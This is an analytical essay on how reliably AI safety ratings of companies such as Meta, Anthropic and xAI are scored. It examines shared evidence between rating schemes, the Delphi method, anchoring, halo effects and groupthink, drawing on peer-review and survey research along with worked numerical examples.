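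No pair of AI safety schemes makes it easy to isolate disagreement over the same evidence, but there are hints of it. In June 2025 SaferAI gave Meta 33% for risk identification and Anthropic 28%. The Index's reviewers, who had the same evidence, named risk identification as one of Anthropic's strengths. This is only a weak sign of disagreement, because they may have meant only that it was strong compared with the rest of Anthropic's framework.

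Even SaferAI's own scores are not all based on the same criteria. In June 2025 it gave Meta 90% on the criterion about defining a risk tolerance in words, but in the later paper it gave 75%. In between, SaferAI had changed the criterion from "most risks" to "all risks". The new wording may explain the whole drop, so the two scores alone don't show that Meta's framework got worse or that the raters changed their minds.

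### Why agreement isn't independent confirmation

The Future of Life Institute's Safety Index is not independent of SaferAI's ratings, so agreement between them is weaker support for either ranking than if each organisation had collected its own evidence. In summer 2025 the Institute imported SaferAI's assessment into the index's frameworks domain. The grading sheet gave reviewers SaferAI's total for each company and its score on every criterion, and they could also consult SaferAI's supporting quotations. The reviewers chose their own grades, but it is impossible to know how they would have graded without SaferAI's scores.

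The arrangement in July 2026 was better because the Future of Life Institute's own reviewers did all the scoring, although the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings, which SaferAI provided. The reviewers judged separately, so their agreement with SaferAI is some evidence that the scoring is reliable. It is much weaker evidence that the criteria were well chosen or the research was thorough, since the Index could also be missing a passage that SaferAI's researchers overlooked or an important question that their criteria left out.

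Shared evidence can inflate the correlation between two schemes' scores, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the real differences between companies have a variance of 1 and that the errors in each scheme's scores also have a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the two schemes' scores have a correlation of 1/2, or 0.5. If half of each scheme's error variance comes from evidence that they share, the correlation rises to 1.5/2, or 0.75, although neither scheme has become more accurate.

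AI Lab Watch isn't fully independent of the Index either. In summer 2025 and July 2026, the Institute used Stein-Perlman's tracker of technical safety research as evidence in its existential safety domain. AI Lab Watch and the Index both rate Google DeepMind well above Meta, but if the tracker missed some of Meta's research, that could have lowered Meta's score in both.

Disagreement is easier to interpret when scorers share evidence. The summer 2025 reviewers gave Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI the same score of 1.50, although they had SaferAI's scores of 26%, 22% and 19% and the passages behind them. The difference must therefore have come from how the reviewers judged the frameworks, weighted the criteria or how coarsely they graded, rather than from other documents they had found.

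## Does Delphi-style discussion improve agreement?

Several of the schemes above settle disagreements by having the raters talk until they agree on a score. Discussion usually makes raters agree more, but it doesn't guarantee that a second panel would reach the same score or that the score is more accurate. The Delphi method is an old attempt to let experts learn from each other without the drawbacks of a meeting, and researchers have proposed using it to grade safety frameworks.

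### How a Delphi study works

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the Air Force. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". They asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. The experts' answers converged, but nobody found out whether the right number was in the final range.

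In a typical Delphi study, participants first answer a questionnaire on their own. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and ask the same questions again. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend or reconsider it.

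Suppose seven raters score a company's commitment to outside review, and their first-round scores are 10, 25, 25, 50, 50, 75 and 90%, with a median of 50%. The rater who gave 10% explains that the company promises a review only "where appropriate", and the rater who gave 90% points to an appendix that names the reviewer. After reading both explanations, the raters score again and give 25, 25, 50, 50, 50, 75 and 75%. They now agree more, but the published score hasn't changed because the median is still 50%.

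*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains the purpose of each part of the procedure. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, because a group in a meeting tends to follow whoever talks most, regardless of how much that person knows. Controlled feedback reduces "noise", meaning talk that serves individual or group interests instead of the problem. Taking the median as the group's answer reduces the pressure to conform, since nobody has to agree and a wide spread of answers may remain at the end. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, however, Dalkey (1968) reports that wide first-round differences mostly narrowed with every further round.

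### Almanac questions

There is no answer key for safety grades, so it's hard to check whether feedback makes them more accurate. In 1968 Dalkey's team asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions with known answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, and their guesses on the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Between rounds, the students saw the group's median and quartiles.

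After this feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. Dalkey considered this a real but unimpressive gain. The answers had moved towards each other much more than towards the truth, and he concluded that they had converged too much.

Part of the gain came from convergence alone. The students who kept their first answers had tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true number is 100, half the group sticks to answers that average 110, and the other half starts with an average of 160. The group's average is 135. If the second half moves halfway towards that figure, to 147.5, the group's average falls to about 129. The group is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned anything new about telephones. Dalkey found that answers also moved somewhat towards the truth for reasons this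 doesn't explain, but they moved much more strongly towards the median. Convergence would make safety grades more accurate in this way only if the raters who kept their first grades were also the more accurate ones, which they might not be.

In the first round of the experiments, the group's average error was larger on questions where the answers were more spread out, so agreement was some evidence of accuracy. After feedback, the error was larger relative to the spread. The same amount of agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy once raters have seen each other's scores.

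Dalkey also compared questionnaires with meetings. Two groups of five graduate students answered 20 questions, each group using discussion for half and questionnaires for the other half. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the consensus from discussion on 7. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. In a second experiment, 23 people first received anonymous feedback, which improved their median on 8 of 20 questions and worsened it on 4. They then discussed the questions in small groups, which improved the median on another 9 questions but worsened it on 8.

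Dalkey also saw little value in a group's answer if another group of equally competent experts would give a very different one. To measure reproducibility, his team repeatedly drew random pairs of groups from the students' answers and correlated the groups' medians over 20 questions. The correlation rose steadily with group size, so simply combining more answers made the result more reproducible.

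Sackman, also at RAND, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), and would have kept it only as an informal exercise, if at all. Dalkey's results are better than that suggests, at least for questions with numerical answers. But Sackman's criticism is harder to dismiss when there is no answer to check against, as with most judgments of a safety framework.

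### An A–F rubric for safety frameworks

The rubric that Alaga and colleagues proposed for safety frameworks in 2024 has seven criteria, which 21 indicators spell out.

| Group | Criterion | What graders ask |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard is it to meet the commitments? |
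| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people who implement it have the resources and autonomy to do so? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? |

Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). A grade combines three judgments: how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. For a C, the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement, and the company's effort falls just short of what the stakes require. For a D, the framework partially satisfies the criterion and needs major improvement, and the effort is inadequate. The three judgments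 can support different grades. If a framework satisfies the core of a criterion but needs major improvement, one grader may choose a C and another a D. Alaga and colleagues expect the middle grades to be hard to separate. They illustrate the rubric with grades for five hypothetical frameworks, which can't show how often real graders would agree.

One of three suggested ways to apply the grading criteria is a survey, in which independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade a framework on each criterion and may add their reasons. The organisers average the grades and can also report their variance. A survey takes less work than a Delphi study and produces a clear result, but its rigid format may miss some of what matters about a framework.

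A Delphi study starts with the same survey. Participants then receive the group's grades and anonymous summaries of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may change their grades. The organisers can repeat this until everyone agrees, but Alaga and colleagues don't require consensus, and they say the final report should include disagreements. They expect participants to give more thoughtful grades after hearing new arguments, but warn that workshops take time to arrange, response rates may be low, and participants may follow leading experts instead of the best arguments.

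In an audit, the graders also see confidential documents and may interview staff or visit the company's offices. This should help most with criteria such as compliance and empowerment, which a published framework can cover only in part. Audits take more time, may cost more money, and depend on the company's cooperation. The auditors would probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which would make it hard for a second team to check their grades.

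The workshop departs significantly from Dalkey's design because participants discuss the grades together and can hear who defends which view. The written summaries are anonymous, so Dalkey's evidence for anonymous feedback supports only the written part of the proposal.

The rubric also gives a reason not to remove disagreement too quickly. Under the transparency criterion, Alaga and colleagues note that an imprecise commitment can leave two people with different ideas of what the company has promised, and they want graders to penalise this. When graders disagree in the first round, the cause may be imprecise wording in the framework. If the workshop then persuades everyone to adopt one reading, the grades will agree even though the framework is still as vague as before.

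### Within panels and between panels

Discussion can affect agreement within a panel differently from agreement between panels. In a simple model, two panels of seven raters score the same companies, and each panel publishes its average. The companies' true scores have a variance of 1, and so does each rater's independent error.

| What happens before the final scores | Agreement between members of a panel | Agreement between the two panels' averages |
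|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| All members adopt their panel's average | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| All members adopt one member's score | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Discussion halves each member's error variance | 0.67 | 0.93 |

If everyone adopts the average, the members agree perfectly, but they would have published the same score without discussion. If everyone adopts one member's score, the panel discards the other six opinions, and its result is no more reliable than a single rater's. Discussion makes the published score more reproducible only when members correct their errors. But someone who measured only the agreement within each panel would rate the discussion that corrected errors as the least successful of the three.

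The most direct test comes from grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* describes the usual procedure. Three or more panel members write critiques of an application and give it preliminary scores. The whole panel then discusses it, usually in person, and votes on a final score. This resembles the workshop that Alaga and colleagues propose, but without the anonymous first stage.

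*Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) examines the social pressures in such meetings. In an earlier experiment, Pier's group recruited experienced NIH reviewers for four mock panels, which all discussed and scored the same pool of recent applications. Before discussion, Krippendorff's alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08, barely better than chance. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between the four panels' final scores. Reviewers in the same panel had reached fair agreement, but their scores did not predict those of the other panels.

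The applications may have been similar in quality, which would lower agreement between panels even if the reviewers were good. If so, differences in quality can't explain the high agreement within panels, and most of that agreement must have come from the discussions. If three reviewers with a reliability of 0.08 scored separately and averaged their scores, the Spearman-Brown formula would predict agreement of about 0.22 between such groups. The panels that discussed the applications agreed less than that, but there were only four panels, so the difference could be due to chance.

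Pier's group also analysed videotapes of the meetings and found that "score calibration talk", in which reviewers discuss the scoring itself, played a pivotal role in how scores varied. Perhaps each panel worked out its own idea of what a given score meant. The group also observed that members anchor their scores to those the assigned reviewers announce, which would make each panel converge on a different value.

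Other evidence from grant review mostly supports the same conclusion. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that Fogelholm and colleagues found an inter-rater reliability of about 0.23 for medical research, which leaves discussion plenty of room to improve agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites two studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement but did not make the final score more reliable. In its own data on European research grants, groups of usually three experts scored each proposal separately and then met to agree on a score. Their separate scores already agreed well, both with one another and with the score after the meeting, so discussion had little room to improve agreement.

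Choosing different reviewers may not help much either. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test whether agreement depended on factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Most of the effects they found were small.

These results may not carry over fully to safety frameworks. Grant reviewers judge how promising research is, and they can't look up the answer. Framework raters spend more of their time checking whether a text contains something, and discussion is better suited to correcting mistakes in those checks.

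### A Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to assess AI risks, though not companies. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks, such as loss of privacy and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They judged how severe each risk was, how vulnerable 14 industries and seven types of actor (including AI developers and users) were to it, and how responsible each type of actor was for addressing it. Except when naming their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

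The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. In the later rounds, they saw charts of the group's previous ratings and anonymous comments from other experts. They could revise their own ratings from the previous round, which were already filled in on the questionnaire.

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with more than 60% on the median itself. Their supplement gives the second threshold as 50%, and their chart captions include only the first condition. Experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating of an actor was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable".

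Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and less about cases in the middle. This is plausible, but the consensus rule may exaggerate the difference. Because the scale stops at 5, a median of 5 means that at least half of the experts chose it, whereas the median can be 3 even if fewer than half chose 3. For example, if 45 of 100 experts choose 3, 25 choose 2 and 25 choose 4, then 95% are within one point of the median, but this doesn't count as consensus because too few chose exactly 3.

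If Saeri and colleagues applied only the first condition, however, the rule would favour the middle of the scale, because three of the five levels lie within one point of a 3 but only two lie within one point of a 5. In that case, 14% would indicate deep disagreement. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which version of the rule produced them.

A similar pattern would be a problem for safety grades, because many rankings depend on the companies in the middle. Alaga and colleagues also expect trouble with the middle of their scale.

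More rounds of discussion won't necessarily produce agreement, because some disagreements are about values. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, so better evidence could in principle settle it. They see disagreement about responsibility as mostly a question of values, such as how far a supplier of computing power should answer for what others do with it. Raters of safety frameworks can disagree about facts, such as whether a company has appointed an independent reviewer, and also about whether its safeguards are proportionate to the stakes, which depends partly on how much risk each rater finds acceptable.

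### Convergence without persuasion

Some experts in a Delphi study may agree from the start, so working out how much of the final consensus came from the feedback requires comparing the last round with the first. But agreement can rise even if none of the experts found an argument convincing.

One possible reason is dropout. In the AI risk study, 58 of the 272 experts, or 21%, did not complete all three rounds. In an invented example with the same dropout rate, 100 experts rate an item in the first round. Of these, 56 give it a 4, 30 give it a 3 or a 5, and 14 give it a 1 or a 2. Only 86% are within one point of the median, so there is no consensus. Then 21 experts leave, including 10 of those who gave a 1 or a 2, 5 of those who gave a 4, and 6 of those who gave a 3 or a 5. Among the remaining 79, 95% are within one point of the median and 65% are exactly on it. The item now passes both conditions,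 although nobody has changed a rating.

People whose ratings are far from the group's may well be more likely to drop out, for instance because they tire of defending their view. The figures above do not show that this happened in the AI risk study. An organiser can check for it by comparing the first-round ratings of people who stayed with the ratings of everyone who started, and by measuring convergence only among people who completed every round.

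Clearer definitions can also make ratings converge. Saeri and colleagues consider this one of the benefits of the Delphi method, since experts who differ only because they misunderstood a term can correct their ratings. One expert in their study wanted another type of actor for people denied a loan or a job because of a biased AI system, though the list already included "affected stakeholders", which seems to cover them. An expert who overlooked that category could easily have rated AI users as more vulnerable than someone who had noticed it.

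Discussion can expose an ambiguous question, but only the people who wrote the question can fix it. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems. When experts rated who was responsible for it, some had harm to AI systems in mind and others harm to humans. The discussion revealed this difference, and Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main charts.

When raters agree more because a term is better defined, discussion may be unnecessary, since separate raters might have agreed just as well if they had received the better wording at the start. If a panel clears up a term in discussion but nobody changes the rubric, a second panel will have the same misunderstanding.

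### What discussion can fix

The case for discussion is strongest when raters have missed or misread something, as often happened in the first edition of the Transparency Index. Suppose a company describes its whistleblower policy in an appendix. The policy deserves 50%, but each of five raters has a 30% chance of missing it and giving 0%. Panels that average separate scores will publish 35% on average, but individual panels could publish anything from 0 to 50%. If the raters compare their evidence first, the panel will miss the policy only if all five raters did, which happens about 0.2% of the time. In this example, discussion brings the raters into agreement on the correct score and makes a second panel almost certain to reach it too. Averaging does worse on agreement, repeatability and accuracy because it gives a rater who missed the appendix the same weight as one who saw it.

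In one of Dalkey's experiments, participants who received summaries of other people's reasons improved no more than a control group who received only the numbers. This seems to be weak evidence against having raters share reasons, because the experiment covered only 20 questions and the students had no reference books, so they couldn't check whether a reason was any good. Raters scoring safety practices can check. For example, if one rater says the policy is in the appendix, another can open the document.

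Discussion is less useful when raters disagree even though they have read the passage correctly. The two raters in the first section's example, who gave the same statement of risk tolerance 25% and 50%, had both followed the rubric. After discussion they may settle on 25%, while another pair with the same disagreement may settle on 50%. Each pair would agree perfectly, but the score would still depend on which pair gave it. Discussion would make the scores more reproducible only if it led to a written rule that other raters could apply.

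## How does anchoring affect scores?

Raters can influence one another without discussion, because someone who sees a number before scoring tends to give a score closer to it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, called this anchoring. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10 and 45% in the group whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

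Researchers measure the strength of anchoring by dividing the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between their anchors. For the wheel, this index is 20/55, or 36%. An index of 0% would mean that the anchors had no effect, and 100% that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

Anchoring also affects experts. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents and students to tour and appraise a house, and varied the listing price they saw within each group. Both groups' appraisals rose with the listing price. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% in a later experiment with professional agents. At that rate, raising the listing price an agent sees by $30,000 would raise their valuation by about $20,000.

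A listing price, unlike the number on a wheel, usually carries some information because the seller knows the house, so an agent who moves partway towards it may be behaving sensibly. So may a rater who moves towards a competent colleague's score. If the two raters are equally reliable, the best estimate of the true score is the average of the scores they would give separately. Anchoring is a bias only to the extent that people move further than the information justifies. But even when the move is justified, the second score is no longer independent of the first.

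### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number they have seen, move towards a more plausible value, and stop too early. The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished work. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. A rater who forms a provisional score after the first pages of a framework could likewise adjust it too little while reading the rest.

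A later explanation is selective recall. The anchor makes people think of evidence that fits it, and they base their judgment on that evidence.

The invented company in the first section promised not to deploy a model that posed an "unacceptable risk" of certain harms. With insufficient adjustment, a reviewer who thinks a first score of 75% is too generous might go down one level at a time and stop at 50%, the first level she can defend. If the first score had been 10%, she might have gone up and stopped at 25%. With selective recall, she would notice the firm wording "will not" and the two named outcomes after seeing 75%, but the undefined adjectives after seeing 10%.

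If selective recall is the main cause of anchoring, written reasons for the first score could strengthen the anchor, because a reviewer who reads them first starts with the passages that support that score. But reasons also make a bad score easier to spot, so hiding them could do more harm than good. Asking reviewers to look for a passage that contradicts the first score would be a natural precaution.

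### Anchors in the published schemes

The clearest possible case of anchoring is the review that Stelling and colleagues carried out for SaferAI, because the reviewers checked a colleague's scores instead of giving their own. A reviewer checking a score of 25% may ask whether it is defensible instead of whether she would have given it herself, and the first question is easier to answer yes to. When two neighbouring levels are both defensible, the reviewer will usually keep the first researcher's choice.

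In the AI Safety Index, a company's previous grade could act as an anchor. The Future of Life Institute doesn't say whether reviewers had the old grades in front of them in 2026, but those grades are public and most of the reviewers had helped to produce them. Suppose a company got a C (2.0) last time and now deserves a B (3.0). With an anchoring index of 36%, it would get 2.64, a C+. Anchoring would therefore hide part of any real improvement or decline.

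The Institute also gave reviewers the most relevant provisions of the EU Code of Practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois as a "baseline reference". It told them that these did not prescribe grading thresholds and encouraged them to use their own judgment. A legal provision isn't a number, so this is anchoring only in a looser sense. But one reviewer might treat compliance with the law as worth a C and adjust from there, while another might start from a D. The provisions would then affect how strict the grades are more than how companies rank.

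Material like this seems to have some influence on scores. The Institute also supplied a summary of Chinese regulation so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies by American and European assumptions, which are themselves anchors. The Institute says in its report that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment. That may be reasonable, since regulation affects how companies behave.

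In the Delphi study of AI risks, experts may have anchored on their own earlier answers, which Saeri and colleagues filled in on the later questionnaires to reduce the burden on respondents. Each risk required 28 ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, in addition to the questions on severity. Because experts could keep an answer by doing nothing, those who left a rating unchanged may have had a settled view or may simply have moved on to the next question. Saeri and colleagues did consider anchoring when choosing a time horizon. They chose five years partly because a shorter horizon might have anchored experts too heavily on what AI systems can do now.

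The Foundation Model Transparency Index could likewise anchor on its draft scores when revising them, in which case companies would gain less from a good reply than they should.

### Reputation and the halo effect

A company's reputation can also affect its scores through the halo effect, in which a general impression, or an impression of one quality, influences judgments of other qualities. A rater who thinks Anthropic is more careful than xAI may read "we will take appropriate measures" as a serious promise in Anthropic's framework and as an evasion in xAI's.

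Halo effects and anchoring can be hard to tell apart in the final scores, but they have different causes. Anchoring requires a starting value, which can be as arbitrary as a number from a spun wheel. A halo effect requires an opinion about the company and can arise before anyone has scored anything. Hiding a colleague's first score removes only the anchor, and hiding the company's name removes only the halo effect. Halo effects also tend to spread across criteria, whereas a first score of 25% on whistleblowing has no obvious influence on the score for red-teaming.

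Academic reviewers have a similar problem when they know who wrote a paper. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies of this, including *Nobel and novice: Author prominence affects peer review* (Huber and colleagues, 2022).

Whether a company's reputation should count depends on what the scheme measures. The AI Safety Index covers conduct, so its reviewers had good reason to lower Meta's governance score for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. SaferAI scores only what a framework commits the company to, so the same wording should get the same score regardless of which company wrote it.

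### A trial with peer reviewers

Exam boards that use a second marker can show or hide the first mark. Comparing second marks under the two conditions would show directly how much seeing the first mark matters. In the nearest equivalent in peer review, a field experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. Those changes could reflect respect for colleagues' opinions rather than anchoring.

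Indirect evidence also comes from computer science conferences, where reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then revise their scores. Liu and colleagues collected figures showing that only 9.8% of reviews changed in score at NeurIPS 2016, and 13% at ACL 2018. Reviewers may be anchoring on their first scores, or the replies may not be very convincing.

Liu and colleagues tested for anchoring in a randomised trial. They asked 108 computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, to review the same invented paper. Half of them, the control group, saw an animated graph in which the method raised a result from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw the graph frozen on its first frame, where the result rose only to 2.23. After the second group had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page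 and let them revise their scores. The experimenter blamed a technical fault because reviewers might otherwise have penalised the authors for a mistake. Both groups had then seen the same paper, so without anchoring their average scores should have been the same.

| Mean score | Frozen graph | After the correction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

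"Evaluation" means how well the paper's evidence supported its conclusions, which the frozen graph affected most. The revised scores did not differ significantly from the control group's on either measure (p = 0.61 for both).

This null result doesn't rule out a remaining gap. Liu and colleagues measured each gap as the probability that a randomly chosen control reviewer gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the other group, with ties counting half. For Evaluation, this was 64% before the correction and 49% after it, with a 95% interval of 38 to 59%. The interval excludes 64%, so the gap had very probably shrunk. For the Overall score, it was 59% before the correction and 50% after it, with an interval of 40 to 61%. That interval includes 59%, so the Overall gap may not have shrunk at all.

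The mean scores lead to the same conclusion. The Overall gap fell from 0.52 points to 0.13 after the correction. The variances reported by Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.7 for the remaining gap. Anchoring as strong as in the wheel experiment would have left a gap of about 0.19, well inside that interval.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial may have been too small, because scores varied more than they had expected. They had planned to detect a difference of 0.25 points. With the variances they observed, the usual formula gives 80% power only for a difference of about 0.7 points, which is more than the entire initial gap. Even with the average variance they had expected, the formula gives about 0.6, so the planned figure seems optimistic.

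Anchoring may affect less confident reviewers more. Among reviewers who were at least fairly confident in their review, the revised and control groups both gave an average overall score of 6.00. Among the less confident, the revised group averaged 5.62 and the control group 6.15, but each group had only 13 such reviewers, and Liu and colleagues treat the difference as a reason for further research. If the difference is real, it would matter for raters who score criteria outside their field.

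The trial is most relevant where raters revise their own scores, as in the Transparency Index or the Delphi study. Its reviewers edited their original form, much like the experts whose answers Saeri and colleagues had filled in. But a corrected graph is unusually clear evidence, and raters can more easily keep their original scores after seeing a company's reply or another expert's opinion. The trial also didn't test anchoring on someone else's score, which is the main concern with SaferAI's review.

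### An experiment on safety frameworks

Neither Stelling and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute mentions a test for anchoring when describing their scoring, so the evidence above comes from other fields. But an experiment on anchoring in safety framework scores would not be especially difficult.

Researchers could select 12 passages from real frameworks, each paired with one of SaferAI's criteria. Every rater would score all 12 with the same rubric. For each passage, the researchers would randomly show each rater a first score of 25%, a first score of 75% or no first score. One rater would see Meta's statement of risk tolerance with 25% beside it, and another would see it with 75%. If scores averaged 40% with the low anchor and 54% with the high one, the anchoring index would be the 14-point difference in scores divided by the 50-point difference in anchors, or 28%. Comparing these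 averages with the scores from raters who saw no first score would show whether high and low anchors shift scores by the same amount.

Half the raters would see the passages without company names. Terms such as "Responsible Scaling Policy" and "Safety Advisory Group" also identify a company to anyone who knows the field, so the researchers would have to replace these too, and ask raters at the end which companies they had recognised. If there is a halo effect, seeing the names should raise the scores of admired companies and lower those of distrusted ones. These changes could cancel out in an average over all companies, so the researchers would also need to ask each rater's opinion of each company after the scoring.

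A further condition would help separate anchoring from sensible deference. The researchers would tell some raters that a computer had picked the first scores at random, and tell others that the scores came from an experienced colleague. Any shift toward a score that raters know is random is anchoring. If raters shift further toward the colleague's score, the difference comes from trust in the colleague or a wish to agree. As in Liu and colleagues' trial, the researchers would have to conceal the real purpose until the end, because raters who know it may resist the anchors.

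The experiment could be fairly small. Suppose different raters' scores for the same passage have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If each rater scored only one passage, detecting a 10-point difference between the high and low anchors with 80% power would take about 63 raters per anchor. If each rater instead scored 12 passages, four under each condition, their own scores could be compared across conditions, and fewer than 20 raters could be enough to detect the same difference. Measuring the effects of company names and of the first score's source would take more raters, because those comparisons are between different raters.

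### Agreement after review

Anchoring inflates agreement when the first rater's score is the second rater's anchor, because part of the first rater's error then appears in both scores. In a simple model, companies' true scores and each rater's errors have a variance of 1. The second rater either scores without seeing the first score or moves 36% of the way towards it, as in the wheel experiment.

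| | First score hidden | First score visible |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Reliability of their average according to the Spearman-Brown formula | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Actual reliability of their average | 0.67 | 0.64 |

When the second rater can see the first score, the average of the two scores is slightly less reliable than when the first score is hidden, because the first rater's errors count for more than the second's. But the raters seem to agree much better, so someone who applied the usual formula would conclude that the average was highly reliable.

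Correcting for chance doesn't remove the agreement that anchoring adds. Suppose two raters who score separately would choose the same level for 60% of company-criterion pairs, and chance alone would produce 30% agreement. Kappa is then 0.43. If the second rater sees the first scores and accepts half of those she would otherwise have changed, agreement rises to 80%. Chance agreement depends only on how often each rater uses each level, so it may hardly change. If it stays at 30%, kappa rises to 0.71. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement has gone from "moderate" to "substantial", even though neither rater has improved. An agreement rate from SaferAI's review would have the same flaw, because reviewers may not object to a score even when they would have chosen a different one.

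If the returning reviewers of the AI Safety Index all anchor on a company's last published grade, their new grades will be closer together and the intraclass correlation will be higher, even if the old grade was wrong.

When each rater has a different anchor, agreement can fall instead. In the Delphi study, an expert who rated a group's vulnerability as 2 in the first round later found the 2 already filled in, but might have chosen 3 on a blank form. Seeing the group's ratings could have raised agreement, so the study's consensus rates could be either too low or too high. Giving half the experts blank forms would have shown how much the earlier answers affected the ratings.

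## Can groupthink make a panel look reliable?

Groupthink is the suppression of doubt in a close-knit group whose members want to be unanimous. It can make a panel look reliable if someone measures agreement after the members have talked. But raters can also agree on a wrong score without pressure, or even without meeting, and their scores alone won't show whether groupthink caused the agreement.

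### Janis's theory

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in 1972 to explain disastrous decisions by American governments, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He thought groupthink was likely when a group was cohesive and met some further conditions, such as members with similar backgrounds and little contact with outsiders, a leader who announced a preference early, or stress. The symptoms are that members overrate their own group, explain away warnings, keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who dissents. As a result, the group considers few options, neglects unfavourable information and makes no plan for failure.

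A small team that scores AI companies could meet some of these conditions. Suppose its members have worked together for months and the report is due on Friday. One of them thinks a company's 50% score for governance is too generous but says nothing, the others take her silence for agreement, and nobody revisits the score.

The evidence for the theory is weak. Janis relied mainly on case studies of decisions he already knew had failed. Anyone who knows how the invasion ended can easily find suppressed doubts in the records, and researchers pay less attention to harmonious groups that decided well. In 1993 Aldag and Fuller argued that research had not supported the theory as a whole. In a 1998 review of 25 years of research, Turner and Pratkanis found mixed support for the theory, including for its claim that cohesion leads to bad decisions.

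### Conformity, status and common knowledge

Researchers have better evidence for some narrower effects that don't require a cohesive group. One is conformity, moving towards other people's answers because they hold them rather than because of their reasons. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, several actors gave the same obviously wrong answer to a simple question, and some participants repeated it. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recount in *Social Influence among Experts* that some participants later admitted they had not wanted to "foul up" his results. If a rater says 25% only because four colleagues have just said 25%, her score adds no information to theirs.

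Status also affects how readily reviewers change their scores. Teplitskiy's group recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to review 47 research proposals for the field experiment with fictitious colleagues' scores, described in the previous section. In the 30 control reviews, reviewers saw only their own scores again, and nobody changed one. Very highly cited reviewers changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than others, and women changed theirs about 13 points more often than men. The reviewers were anonymous, which limits social pressure, so many of these changes probably reflect trust in the other scores more than conformity.

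Raters who don't change their scores gain influence over the group's average. Suppose a well-known professor gives a company 75% and two junior raters each give it 25%, for an average of 41.7%. If the junior raters move halfway towards the professor and the professor doesn't move, the scores become 75%, 50% and 50%, and the average rises to 58.3%. The raters now agree more closely, and the company has gained about 17 points without any new evidence. Deferring to the professor would be reasonable if the professor were the better judge, but in the medical experiment, a reviewer's citation record had almost no relation to how close their score was to the other reviewers' average (a correlation of 0.06).

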